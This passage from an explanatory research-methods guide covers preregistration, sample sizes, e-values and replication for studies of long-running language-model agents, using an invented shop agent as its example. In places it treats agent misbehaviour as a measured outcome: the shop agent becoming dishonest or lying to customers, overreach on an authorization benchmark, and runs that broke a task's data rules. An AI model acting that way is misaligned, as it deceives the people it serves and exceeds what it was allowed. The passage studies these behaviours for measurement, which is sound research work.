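| Measure | For each run, the average over sessions 181–200 minus the average over sessions 1–20 |
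| Agent | The exact model version, temperature, token limits, scaffold version and memory settings, with every prompt in full |
| Shop | The software version, and seeds generated from a lottery draw on a named date after the freeze |
| Judge | The exact version and full prompt, with the arm labels hidden |
| Runs | 10 per arm, or more if the power calculation requires it, in a random order set in advance |
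| Test | For each hypothesis, a two-sided t-test with one value per run and a threshold of 0.05/3; the difference must also have the predicted direction |
| Exclusions | Only server failures before the end of session 1, with a replacement run on the next seed; if the shop closes early, the last 20 sessions before closure replace sessions 181–200 |
| Stopping | Nobody opens the value scores until the last run ends, and nobody adds runs afterwards |
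| Earlier exposure | 20 exploratory runs, 40 listed scores, 6 more scores made up during the search, 4 versions of the judge's prompt and no earlier holdout batch |
| Amendments | The date, the reason and the results that the researchers had seen by then |
| Reporting | All three results and the full register of runs |

The plan should also say how the researchers will interpret a failed test, and which isolation checks they will make.

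The plan also needs a rule for running out of money. One experiment in *Visible but Not Avoided* stopped after 179 of about 2,484 planned calls because its account, which other projects also used, reached its spending limit. A stop like this doesn't favour any result, but researchers who haven't planned for it can look at the partial data before deciding whether to count them. The shop researchers could state in advance that they will report an incomplete batch without testing it.

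### A register of every run

A plan can't reveal a batch that nobody mentions, so the researchers also need a register of every run they start. The software that launches the runs should write each entry before the first session begins, because people may forget a run that crashed or gave a disappointing result. Part of the invented register might look like this:

| Run | Stage and arm | Seed | How it ended | Use |
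|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-20 | Exploratory, memory wiped | 1020 | Completed session 200 | Search |
| T-01 | Software test | 5001 | Researcher stopped it in session 4 | None |
| H-01 | Holdout, memory on | 7312 | Completed session 200 | Test |
| H-02 | Holdout, memory wiped | 7313 | Server failed in session 1 | Excluded; H-21 replaces it |
| H-03 | Holdout, memory on | 7314 | Shop closed in session 150 | Test |

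Each entry should also give the start time, the number of tokens and the location of a complete copy of the setup. *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (Sarangi, Puelma Touzel and colleagues, 2026) offers software that saves each run's configuration, seeds and logs and links them to the hypothesis the run was for, so that a reader can trace a claim back to the runs behind it.

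Keeping a copy of the setup is important because files change. In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026), a preregistered study of language models used as observers, 19 early runs relied on configuration files outside their own folders. Those files later changed, and the exact setup can no longer be reproduced, so the study treats every conclusion from those runs as exploratory. Its list of costs includes aborted and voided runs so that the failed attempts remain visible.

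The shop researchers can check the register against the provider's bill. If the register lists 40 full runs of 20 million tokens each, the bill should show about 800 million tokens, plus small amounts for tests and failures. A bill for 1.2 billion tokens would suggest that a batch of 20 runs is missing from the register. This check works only if the researchers use a separate account for the study and disclose its bill, and someone who wanted to cheat could still run the extra batch on another account.

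### Tests that allow stopping at any time

Researchers may have good reasons not to fix the number of runs. The drift might be so strong that half the planned runs would be enough, or a result might be borderline and a few more runs would settle it. If they use e-values, they can check the results as often as they like.

An e-value is a number that is never negative and has an average of at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. It works like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against the null hypothesis at fair odds. If the null hypothesis is true, the gambler can't expect to make a profit and will seldom become rich. When researchers multiply the e-values from successive independent runs or pairs of runs, the running product *E*ₙ satisfies

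Pr(*E*ₙ ≥ 1/α for any *n*) ≤ α

This limit on the error rate protects against optional stopping because it holds "for any *n*", which covers every possible stopping point at once. An ordinary p-value limits the error rate only at one planned sample size.

Suppose the shop researchers pair each memory-on holdout run with a run from the wiped arm and record whether honesty fell more in the memory-on run. If memory has no effect, the answer is yes for half the pairs, ignoring ties. The researchers bet that the true share of yes answers is 80%, so they multiply the e-value by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for each yes and by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for each no. The bet is fair because the average factor under the null hypothesis is 0.5 × 1.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1. With a threshold of 0.05/3 for each hypothesis, they need an e-value of at least 60.

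If the first nine pairs are all yeses, the researchers have 1.6⁹, or 69, and can stop. If one of the nine is a no, they have 1.6⁸ × 0.4, or 17, and need to continue. With 11 yeses out of 12, they have 1.6¹¹ × 0.4, or 70, and can stop. They may check the result after every pair, or pause for a month and then add more pairs, but they must keep multiplying the same number. If they start again from 1 after a run of bad results, they are again making separate attempts.

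This freedom makes the test weaker. A one-sided sign test planned for exactly 10 pairs would pass with nine yeses, because the chance of nine or more is 11/1,024, or 1.1%. The same result gives an e-value of only 27. The size of the bet also matters. If the true share is 80%, the researchers need just over 20 pairs on average. If it is only 60%, the e-value from this bet will usually shrink in the long run, even though the drift is real. They should therefore base the bet on a cautious estimate of the effect, not on the inflated one from the exploratory runs, and write it into the plan.

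### The reusable holdout

E-values let researchers keep testing a hypothesis they have already chosen, but they don't make it valid to form a new hypothesis from the holdout results and test it on the same runs. In *The reusable holdout* (2015), Cynthia Dwork and colleagues described a method for doing this safely. The researchers never see the holdout data. Instead, they send questions to a program, and each question must have an average as its answer.

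1. The program calculates the average on the exploratory data and on the holdout data.
2. If the two are close, it returns the exploratory average, which tells the researchers almost nothing new about the holdout data.
3. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout average with some random noise added and deducts one unit from a fixed budget. The threshold includes random noise too.
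4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The noise hides individual holdout observations, so researchers can't fit their next question to them. Dwork and colleagues showed that the answers stay accurate even when each question depends on earlier answers.

The method needs far more data than the shop study has. Suppose the researchers want one arm's average on a score from 0 to 1, and want to keep the average bias from reuse below about 0.1. In the simplest version, the noise typically has to be about ten times as large as the most one observation can move the average. With 10,000 observations, the noise is about 0.001. With 10 runs, one run can move the average by 0.1, so the noise is about 1, as wide as the whole scale.

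Reducing the noise to 0.01 would take 1,000 runs per arm, which would cost $40,000 at $1 per million tokens. For $400, the researchers could instead test their new hypothesis on 20 new holdout runs, with no added noise. The method also suits the exploratory results badly, because inflated leads will often disagree with the holdout averages, and each disagreement uses up part of the method's budget.

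Dwork and colleagues addressed the case where researchers have one large dataset and can't get another. A drift researcher could be in that position after collecting thousands of short runs from a model that its provider has since withdrawn. While their model is still available, the shop researchers can simply freeze a second plan and carry out new runs.

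## How many runs does each stage need?

The exploratory stage needs enough runs to shortlist the smallest drift that would matter, and the holdout stage needs enough to detect it. In the invented shop study, testing for a drift of 0.5 standard deviations takes about 84 holdout runs per arm, but the frozen plan's minimum is 10.

### The sample-size formula

To compare the averages of two arms with *n* runs each, researchers need

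*n* = 2(*z*₁ + *z*₂)² / *d*²

Here *d* is the true difference between the arms, in standard deviations across runs of the same arm. The critical value *z*₁ depends on the significance threshold, and *z*₂ is 0.84 for a power of 80%. The formula follows from the test statistic, whose average is *d*√(*n*/2). For the test to reach significance 80% of the time, that average must be 0.84 standard errors above the critical value.

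The shop researchers test three hypotheses at a threshold of 0.05/3, for which *z*₁ is 2.39. If the true shift is 0.5, they need 2 × (2.39 + 0.84)² / 0.25, or about 84 runs per arm. At $1 per million tokens, the 168 runs would cost $3,360. The table gives the number of runs per arm for other shifts and thresholds.

| True shift (standard deviations) | One test at 0.05 | Three tests at 0.05/3 | All 40 scores at 0.05/40 |
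|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 175 | 233 | 368 |
| 0.5 | 63 | 84 | 133 |
| 0.8 | 25 | 33 | 52 |
| 1.2 | 11 | 15 | 23 |

These figures use the normal distribution, and a t-test needs up to three more runs per arm. With 10 runs per arm, the shop study would have less than a 10% chance of confirming a shift of 0.5.

Selection inflates the exploratory estimate, so researchers who use it as *d* will plan too small a study. The smallest significant estimate in the exploratory stage was 0.94, and planning on it gives 24 runs per arm. If the true shift is 0.5, the power is then only about 25%. Planning on 1.2, the average of the significant estimates, gives 15 runs per arm and a power of about 15% for the same true shift.

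*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends setting *d* to the smallest change that would alter a decision, regardless of the first results. For example, the shop's owner might not care about a drop in honesty that loses the shop one customer a year, but might switch the memory off if honesty dropped by 0.5.

The 80% applies to each hypothesis separately. If all three drifts are real and the tests are independent, the chance of confirming all three is 0.8³, or 51%. Raising that to 80% takes about 120 runs per arm.

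### Where the standard deviation comes from

The formula also needs the standard deviation across runs, which researchers have to estimate from a pilot. Jarmak warns against borrowing it from another model or set of tasks, and cites advice from reinforcement-learning research to use at least 20 pilot runs. The shop's 20 exploratory runs can serve as the pilot, but the estimate will be rough, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.76 to 1.48 times its value. Because the required number of runs is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, detecting a fixed drop in the honesty score could take from 48 to about 180 runs per arm. The estimate will also tend to be too low for the chosen scores, because a score is more likely to look significant when it happens to vary little across the exploratory runs.

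Each score needs its own estimate of how many runs to use. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) trained speech models six times with different seeds to see how much their fairness scores varied. These scores measure how unequally a model performs across groups of speakers. The paper then calculated how many seeds per system it would take to detect a given difference between two systems' scores. The answers ranged from 1 to 94, depending on the fairness measure, the speaker groups and the size of the difference. The paper describes these figures as accurate only to an order of magnitude because they rest on six runs.

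There are two easy ways to reduce the spread. One is to use the same environment seeds in both arms and compare matched pairs of runs. The requirement then falls from 84 runs to 84 × (1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the two runs in a pair, so a correlation of 0.5 would halve it. The other is to grade more transcripts in each run, which reduces scoring error but not real differences between runs. If scoring error makes up half the variance, grading twice as many transcripts lowers the requirement to 63. Adding sessions can't replace adding runs, because sessions in the same run depend on one another.

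### Run-to-run variation in coding agents

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much an agent's score varies when nothing about the agent changes. The study tested every combination of three models, two scaffolds and two temperature settings on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real programming problems. Each of the 12 combinations ran on the full benchmark ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

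Depending on the combination, the share of problems solved varied between passes by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.8 points (median 1.5). Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the standard deviation. A new agent that scores two or three points higher on a single pass may therefore be no better than the old one.

The attempts also diverged early. With one model, two attempts at the same problem typically first differed at the fifth token at temperature 1 and at the 56th at temperature 0, which is still within the first 1% of the attempt. In one pair, the first 93 tokens were identical, then one attempt continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". Their first searches were different, and only the second attempt solved the problem.

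Using the formula above with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 passes per agent and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. For improvements of 10 points, they calculate that a single pass is enough in most cases. This single-pass result is an artifact of the approximation, because one pass is not enough to estimate the spread between passes.

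Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, studied one task in more depth. Each agent received a working program that predicts whether a flight will leave late, and tried to improve it. The score was the program's AUC, the chance that it ranks a late flight above a punctual one, measured on a million flights the agent never saw. They combined three coding agents with two models and ran each of the six pairings 52 times.

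The averages of the six agent-model pairings differed by at most 0.0095, while runs of a typical pairing had a standard deviation of 0.0107. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared two pairings on the same model by averaging three runs of each, the weaker one came out ahead in 28% to 44% of all possible draws. Telling two agents on the same model apart would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. They note that they picked the gaps between agents after seeing the data, which makes these figures too optimistic, so a study planned in advance might need more runs.

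### Why these figures don't transfer to drift

The 9 passes in Bjarnason and colleagues' calculation total 4,500 attempts per agent, or 500 per pass. One attempt, scored 0 or 100, has a standard deviation of about 48 points if the agent solves 35% of problems. Averaging the 500 attempts in a pass reduces that to about 2 points or less. Averaging also explains why, on the authorization benchmark, Cao and colleagues found that each model's rate of overreach had a standard deviation below 0.02 across four rounds of rollouts. A run of the shop is a single attempt, so no such averaging reduces the variation between runs.

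The flight-delay scores are a closer match because each run has its own score on a continuous scale. But they measure the quality of a finished product, whereas a drift score is the difference between the averages for the closing and opening sessions, so it contains the noise of both. If the two averages vary equally and independently, the difference has twice the variance of either.

Longer runs may also vary more. Bjarnason and colleagues expect small early differences to grow in longer tasks. They did not test this, and their scaffolds never shortened or summarised the context, which many long-running agents do. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) compared success on short and long tasks in 23,392 attempts by ten models. For one of them, Kimi K2.5, the variance was 2.48 times as high on the longer tasks, but this isn't good evidence that length itself makes runs more erratic. The model's success rate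 also fell from 94.4% to 81.8%, which alone would raise the variance of a pass-or-fail result about 2.8 times. The shop researchers therefore have to measure the spread of their drift scores directly.

### The floor on exact permutation tests

With few runs, researchers often prefer an exact permutation test, which doesn't assume a bell-shaped distribution. They reassign the arm labels to the runs in every possible way and calculate the difference between the arms each time. The p-value is the share of assignments that give a difference at least as large as the observed one. Its smallest possible value depends only on the number of runs. With three runs in each arm, there are 20 possible assignments. Even if every memory-on run scores below every wiped run, swapping the two arms' labels gives an equally large difference in the opposite direction, so the two-sided p-value can't go below 2/20,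 or 0.10.

| Runs per arm | Assignments | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 924 | 0.002 |
| 7 | 3,432 | 0.0006 |

At the shop's threshold of 0.05/3, or 0.017, a significant result requires at least five runs per arm. At 0.05/40, the researchers would need at least seven. Pairing raises the smallest possible p-value, because labels can only be swapped within a pair. *GoAnt* (2026), which compares search methods for financial data with five seeds each, notes that five pairs can't give a two-sided p-value below 0.0625. The shop would need at least seven pairs.

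A test may be able to reach a significance threshold but have little chance of doing so. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a study of AI code review with eight test cases, at first described its p-value floor of 0.0078 as a statement about power, then corrected this after a critical review. By its calculation, the test has 80% power only if one system wins about 80% of the cases and, as the arithmetic implies, ties the rest.

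Armstrong (2026), in *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, calculated the power of comparing five runs with five others in an experiment where models train repeatedly on their own output. Each run was a series of models, measured by the slope of its decline over three generations, and the standard deviation between runs was 0.716. In 200,000 simulations, the exact test detected a true difference of 0.5 16% of the time and a difference of 1.0 48% of the time. It reached 80% at a difference of 1.48, about 2 standard deviations. Five runs per arm are therefore enough to detect a very large difference in drift but would usually miss a moderate one.

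### Rare drift and two-peaked outcomes

Some drift may affect only a few runs. If none of *n* independent runs shows it, the highest rate compatible with that result at the 95% level is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation holds because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Ten clean runs give an upper bound of 26% on the drift rate (3/*n* gives 30%), and 84 give 3.5%. A two-sided interval is wider, and *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), which trains language models with random rewards, gives an upper limit of 37% after no successes in eight runs. For a 95% chance of seeing drift at least once, the shop researchers need 59 runs if it occurs in 5% of runs, and 299 if it occurs in 1%.

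Comparing two rates also takes many runs, because a yes-or-no outcome carries less information than a score. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) trained simulated agents with and without memory and counted how many in each group learned a task. It estimates that detecting a 10-point difference takes 93 seeds and a 5-point difference takes 369. If serious dishonesty appeared in 10% of the shop's memory-on runs and 2% of the wiped ones, the researchers would need about 180 runs per arm to detect the difference at their threshold, and somewhat more for an exact test.

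When a few runs change a lot and the rest don't, the average describes none of them. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026) reports this pattern across tasks, though it measured how far an agent's behaviour departed from that of an unmodified agent, not drift over time. The average departure was about 5%, with a standard deviation of about 7 points. Most tasks were near zero, and a few were much higher.

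Suppose honesty falls by 4 standard deviations in 10% of the memory-on runs and doesn't change in the others. The average shift is 0.4 standard deviations, and detecting it takes about 225 runs per arm because the extreme runs widen the spread. If the researchers instead count the runs in which honesty falls by more than 2 standard deviations, they need about 145 per arm. That cut-off belongs in the frozen plan. Memory could also make half the agents more honest and the other half less honest by the same amount. The average shift would then be zero, so a test of the average would miss the change with any number of runs, but a test of the spread between runs could detect it.

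A few extreme runs can inflate the required sample size even when they aren't what researchers want to study. In Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's main experiment, 10 of the 312 runs broke the task's rules about data, and those 10 included the seven highest scores. Including them raised the typical standard deviation from 0.0107 to 0.0133, which would increase the required number of runs by about half. Researchers can't automatically exclude such runs from a drift study, because breaking the rules may be the drift.

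Jarmak advises caution with power formulas when outcomes fall into two groups, such as complete success and early failure. Researchers can check a formula by planting an effect of known size in real runs. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026) randomly divided 12 runs of one agent into two arms of six and made a random set of attacks fail in one arm. A randomisation test on all the runs detected a planted 2-point effect 74.5% of the time, while a test on one run per arm detected it 12.8% of the time. The shop researchers could randomly divide their wiped runs, lower the honesty scores in one half and count how often the planned test detects the change. With only 10 such runs, they would have to resample them, so the estimate would be rough.

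### Slow drift: longer runs or more runs?

Slow drift may be too small to detect by session 200. Whether researchers should then lengthen the runs or add more runs depends on how the spread between runs grows. Suppose the average shift is 0.5 standard deviations at session 200 and doubles by session 400.

| Spread between runs from session 200 to 400 | Runs per arm at 400 sessions | Total sessions per arm |
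|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 21 | 8,400 |
| Grows with the square root of length | 42 | 16,800 |
| Doubles | 84 | 33,600 |

With 200 sessions per run, the total is 84 × 200, or 16,800 sessions. Longer runs thus halve the total if the spread stays constant. They leave it unchanged if each agent's honesty wanders at random, since the spread of a random walk grows with the square root of its length. If each run drifts steadily at its own rate, the spread grows as fast as the shift, and longer runs double the total needed for the same power. The researchers can see which pattern applies by plotting the spread of the exploratory runs against the session number.

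Longer runs can also reveal changes that start late. If a change starts in session 300, no number of 200-session runs will show it. In *Emergence World* (2026), a platform for simulated societies, ten agents live together for 15 continuous days. The study ran each of its five configurations "several times" and showed one representative run for each. That is reasonable for exploration but not for a confirmatory test.

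### Dividing a fixed budget

Adding holdout runs doesn't help if the exploratory stage misses the drift. Suppose one of the shop's 40 scores has a true shift of 0.5, the other 39 have none, and all are independent. The researchers can afford 100 runs per arm in total, and they carry forward the three scores with the largest differences. A normal approximation gives these chances of success:

| Exploratory runs per arm | Holdout runs per arm | Drift makes the shortlist | Holdout test confirms it | Both |
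|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 24% | 83% | 20% |
| 20 | 80 | 40% | 78% | 31% |
| 40 | 60 | 65% | 63% | 41% |
| 60 | 40 | 81% | 44% | 35% |
| 80 | 20 | 90% | 21% | 19% |

The best split is close to 40/60, and moderate departures from it make little difference. The shop's 10 exploratory runs per arm suit a larger drift, since a shift must be about 1.2 standard deviations to make the shortlist 80% of the time.

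A longer shortlist catches more shifts for a modest increase in runs. If the researchers carry forward 10 scores instead of 3, they catch a shift of 0.5 about 48% of the time instead of 24%, using the same 10 exploratory runs per arm. The stricter threshold of 0.05/10 requires 107 holdout runs per arm instead of 84, about a quarter more.

Researchers who care only about the 40 scores they listed in advance should skip the exploratory stage and test all 40 in one large batch. A batch of 133 runs per arm would detect the drift 80% of the time, whereas the two-stage design with a shortlist of three needs about 190 for the same overall chance. The exploratory stage is worth the extra runs when researchers also want to find changes that aren't on the list.

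### Joint analysis in genetics

Geneticists split their subjects between two stages in a similar way when they searched hundreds of thousands of genetic markers for links with disease. To save money, they tested all the markers on some subjects and only the promising ones on the rest. They usually treated the second stage as a replication and judged each marker on the second group alone. *Joint analysis is more efficient than replication-based analysis* (Skol et al., 2006) showed that combining the data from both stages almost always gives more power, even though it requires a stricter threshold. This held even when the effect size differed between the stages. Skol and colleagues recommended joint analysis especially when at least 30% of the subjects are in the first stage and at least 1% of the markers go on to the second.

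A joint analysis gains by using how strong the first result was, while a replication test uses only the fact that it passed (*Methodological Issues in Multistage Genome-Wide Association Studies*, 2010). The stricter threshold compensates for selecting results in the first stage. In *Two-stage analyses of sequence variants in association with quantitative traits*, for example, the joint analysis corrected for all 3,205 genes in the original search, not just those that reached the second stage.

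For the shop, the researchers could similarly pool the exploratory and holdout runs and test the three chosen scores at 0.05/40. With the 40/60 division, this raises the chance of detecting the drift from 41% to about 50%. The method is valid only if the researchers can count everything they searched, so they would have to search only the 40 listed scores and specify the joint analysis before the first exploratory run. They also can't pool scores from a judge they tuned on the exploratory transcripts.

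The genetic design also saves little money here. Geneticists saved money by testing fewer markers on the second group, but a shop run costs nearly the same whether researchers score 3 values or 40. Researchers can therefore measure all 40 scores on all 100 runs per arm and test each at 0.05/40, which detects the drift 62% of the time. Joint analysis would make more sense if scoring were expensive, for example if people had to read every transcript.

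Joint analysis is more efficient for discovery, but geneticists still need an independent sample to replicate its findings. Its estimate also keeps some of the inflation from the exploratory runs. If the shop's 10 exploratory runs give an estimated shift of 1.2 and 84 holdout runs per arm give 0.5, pooling both sets gives 0.57.

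## What happened when agent findings were tested on new runs?

Some findings about agents have reappeared almost unchanged on new runs, while others have shrunk or disappeared. The four studies in this section are 2026 preprints, which researchers can post without peer review. None follows the full design of the invented shop study. Two examine how errors get into an agent's memory, one examines how models repair code, and only the last looks for a lasting change in an agent's behavior.

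### False notes that multiply

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, studied a form of memory drift in agents that reread their own notes. Such an agent can read a false note, repeat the claim in its answer and save the answer as another note, which makes it more likely to read the false claim next time.

The experiment tests this loop with a single fact. The memory starts with ten notes about an invented company, nine of which give a figure with one wrong digit. At each step, the software picks eight notes at random, asks the agent for the figure and adds the answer to the memory. The software never deletes notes, so after 150 steps there are 160, and at least one is true. The false share therefore can't exceed 159/160, or 99.4%. The seed determines the company and the wrong figure.

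Two runs of the model Gemma 3 27B show how early outcomes can diverge. Chen and colleagues chose them because they had the lowest and highest final shares of false notes among the model's 44 later runs. In both, seven of the first eight notes the agent read were false. In one run, the agent still gave the correct figure in 148 of the 150 steps, and only 7% of the final notes were false. In the other, it gave the false figure at the first step and never gave the correct one, so the share of false notes reached its maximum.

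In the first batch, five models completed three runs each. Eight of the 15 runs ended with 31% or less of their notes false, and the other seven ended with more than half false. Chen and colleagues then carried out 44 new runs per model, or 220 in total. Of these, 39 ended in the low range, 173 in the high range and 8 in between. The new runs again formed two groups with few in between, but the split was no longer nearly even, as 79% of the runs ended with mostly false notes.

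The 15 runs in the first batch gave less information than 15 independent runs would have, because all five models worked on the same three companies. Chen and colleagues estimate a design effect of 3.75, which is the factor by which this overlap shrinks the effective number of runs. The batch was therefore about as informative as 15/3.75, or four, independent runs. If 79% of independent runs end mostly false, two or fewer out of four will do so about 20% of the time, so the first batch could easily have split evenly even though the true balance was far from even.

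### Two predictions about which models are at risk

Chen and colleagues had also found two ways to rank the models by how often their runs end mostly false. The simpler one used how often a model copied the false figure in the first few steps. In the first batch, this ranking's correlation with the outcomes was 0.92 to 0.98 (1 means an identical order), depending on how many steps they counted. With 44 seeds, the correlation was only 0.31 to 0.80, and none of the values was statistically significant. The models' early copying rates had differed by up to 33 percentage points on three companies but by only 6 on 44 companies, which left very little difference to rank them by.

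The second ranking used a fuller description of each model, the copy function γ(*j*/8), which is the probability that the model gives a false figure when *j* of the eight notes it reads are false. Chen and colleagues measured it for each value of *j*, replaced the model with a rule that answers falsely with that probability, and simulated the whole loop. In the first batch, the simulated and real rankings had a correlation of 0.82. With 44 seeds and a copy function measured on the new runs, the two rankings matched exactly. Five models can be ranked in 120 ways, so the two-sided p-value is 2/120, or 0.017.

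The exact match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the copy function came from the same runs whose outcomes it predicted. The table compares those predictions with predictions based on the first three companies.

| Model | First batch, runs ending mostly false | New runs ending mostly false | Prediction from the first 3 companies | Prediction from the 44 new companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
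| Gemma 3 27B | 0 of 3 | 68.2% | 8.5% | 61.4% |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 1 of 3 | 70.5% | 52.2% | 79.5% |
| Phi-4 | 1 of 3 | 72.7% | 39.8% | 80.7% |
| Ministral 8B | 2 of 3 | 81.8% | 55.3% | 83.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 3 of 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The original copy functions still ranked the models fairly well, with a correlation of 0.90, but their predictions were too low by an average of 27 points. For Gemma, they predicted that about one run in 12 would end mostly false, but more than two in three did. Chen and colleagues had not preregistered this comparison. To check whether the new copy functions were just reproducing their own data, the researchers measured them on half the companies and used them to predict results for the other half. This made the predictions only 15% to 16% less accurate, so the method seems to work on new companies, but only if researchers measure the copy function on enough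 of them.

### Registered follow-ups to the memory experiment

Chen and colleagues also tested three patterns they had noticed in their existing data. They registered a prediction for each and ran fresh seeds, and all three predictions failed. One prediction linked the damage a model suffers to its ability to correct the memory unaided. It required a difference of at least 0.30, but the difference in the new data was 0.015. The model that had seemed best at correcting its memory had a baseline of 0.150 over three seeds and 0.729 over seven, so the original pattern came mostly from noise.

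A finding about the timing of a possible remedy held up better. Chen and colleagues added 15 correct notes during each run and varied only when they were added. In the first batch, 20% of runs ended mostly false when the notes came at the start, 33% when they were spread evenly and 40% when they came at the end, compared with 47% when no notes were added. In a test with 220 runs per arm, early notes were still the most useful and late ones the least.

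A more detailed hypothesis, that timing matters most when the number of correct notes is moderate, remains undecided. The estimated effect fell from 0.115 with three seeds to 0.021 with 44. After 1,980 runs, Chen and colleagues calculated that a clear answer would require about 1,895 seeds.

Changing the setup sometimes made more difference than changing the seeds. In runs where only one of the ten original notes was false, the share ending mostly false fell from 53% to 3% when the software picked the notes most similar to the question instead of picking at random. Chen and colleagues had predicted an increase. They had also predicted that fewer than half the runs of larger, more capable models would end mostly false, but 85% did, including all 20 runs of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

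They also replaced the invented companies with 36 real countries or regions and their capitals. When all eight notes were false, agents repeated the error 100% of the time for invented companies, 71% for the third of the capitals they knew least well, and 41% for the third they knew best. An experiment with made-up facts may therefore exaggerate how readily agents copy errors about things they already know.

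### Notes that lose their warnings

An agent can also make a true note in its memory false by shortening it. The invented shop agent might save "the supplier may close in May (unconfirmed)" and later shorten this to "supplier closes in May". Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, tested whether warnings like "unconfirmed" survive more often when the agent writes them as labelled fields. One version of each note gave the source and certainty on separate labelled lines, and the other gave them in brackets after the claim.

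A model received each note along with seven unrelated ones and had to compress all eight into 25 or 12 words. The same model, without access to the original note, then judged whether the compressed memory presented the claim as a fact, presented it as uncertain or left it out. Kwon counted the result as a success only if the memory presented the claim as uncertain.

The idea that labels help warnings survive came from eight notes that Kwon read by hand, in which three of four labelled warnings survived and none of four bracketed warnings did. In a controlled test with ten claims, labels had an advantage of only 3.7 percentage points on both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and both confidence intervals included zero.

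An earlier draft had concluded from the ten claims that the effect disappeared in a proper analysis and that it appeared in some Claude models but not others. Kwon checked the difference between models by having one fixed judge grade all the stored memories again, and the grades agreed 98% of the time. This tested only the grading, not whether the result would hold for other claims, and all ten were about office work.

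Kwon then wrote 50 more claims on subjects such as medicine, news and scheduling, and the larger set showed that both conclusions from the first ten were wrong. Across all 60 claims, labelled warnings survived 30.3% of the time on Haiku and bracketed ones 14.4%, a difference of 15.8 points. Labels did better for 37 claims, brackets did better for 2, and the other 21 were tied. On Sonnet the difference was 15.3 points.

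But Kwon had written the 50 claims after seeing the first ten fail, and might have unintentionally chosen wordings that favoured labels. Repeating the same 60 claims with new seeds would not have revealed such a bias. Kwon therefore wrote another 60 claims on the same subjects and published them with a prediction and a decision rule before running any of them.

The rule allowed one run of the experiment, with three repetitions at each of the two word limits. The effect would count as not replicated if a sign test across claims gave a p-value of 0.05 or more. The prediction about its size would count as failed if the average difference fell outside 8 to 25 points. Labelled warnings survived 28.6% of the time and bracketed ones 13.1%, a difference of 15.6 points (95% confidence interval 11.4 to 20.0). Labelled warnings survived more often for 38 claims, and bracketed ones for 1. The replication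 cost $0.55.

The estimate hardly shrank because the effect was already about six standard errors from zero in the first 60 claims, so the winner's curse could have exaggerated it only slightly.

Like Kwon, the shop researchers should change more than the seeds for their holdout runs. If they wrote new customer complaints after seeing which ones made the agent lie, the holdout runs would also need complaints that were not used in the earlier runs.

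### What the new claims left untested

The replication used the same author, language and model, and the model both compressed the notes and judged the results. New claims can't expose an error that affects every batch, and an early version of Kwon's scoring program had one. When a compressed memory contained two warnings, the blind reader often listed both in a format the program couldn't read, and the program counted them as lost. This affected 6% of the trials and raised the apparent advantage of labels from 4.0 to 9.3 points. Kwon corrected the program before running the larger set of claims.

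Two tests that did not use a language model both indicated that labels help. One was a rule-based program that checks for lost warnings, and the other was Kwon's hand grading of 50 memories. Kwon couldn't see which version each memory came from but did know the hypothesis.

The reason labelled notes work is less certain than the effect. Kwon compared six ways of writing each note to separate the effects of labels, brackets, wording and length. Labels added 9.7 points on Haiku and 12.8 on Sonnet. Lengthening the note without making the warning clearer helped neither model. Putting the warning in full sentences added 12.5 points on Haiku but only 0.6 on Sonnet, so a researcher who tested only one model would have confidently reached an explanation that the other contradicts. Kwon has withdrawn nine claims from earlier drafts, including three that had been the main claim in the title.

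The experiment covers one round of compression under tight limits, and the effect is small at looser limits. It doesn't measure whether an agent that loses its warnings behaves differently after 200 sessions. The shop researchers could test that by having the agent label its notes in one arm but not in the other.

### Code repair on the same tasks

Even when an average effect reappears, the individual cases behind it may change. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) shows this in a programming experiment, where each attempt is short and there is no drift to measure. When a small language model writes a program that fails its tests, developers often show it the failed program and ask for a correction. İşcan tested whether this works better than starting over.

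The experiment used three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters and 290 pairs of a model and a task. In each pair, the model had already failed the task eight times. Every condition allowed four new attempts, and a pair counted as solved if at least one attempt passed both the ordinary tests and a second set that never appeared in the prompt. The conditions included:

- a fresh start, with only the original task
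- the model's failed program and a request to correct it
- the failed program with up to six of the test cases it got wrong
- the failed program with general advice in place of the test cases

An earlier stage had suggested that the failed program alone made models do worse. İşcan registered this as a hypothesis and generated everything again with new seeds. The models, tasks and prompts stayed the same, and the new analysis used no output from the first stage. İşcan used McNemar's test, which counts only the pairs where one condition succeeds and the other fails. The first-stage counts below are those implied by İşcan's power calculation.

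| Comparison | First stage | Fresh seeds | Net difference in each stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh start against failed program alone | 28 to 10 | 25 to 7 | 18 |
| Failed program with test cases against failed program alone | 27 to 9 | 21 to 3 | 18 |

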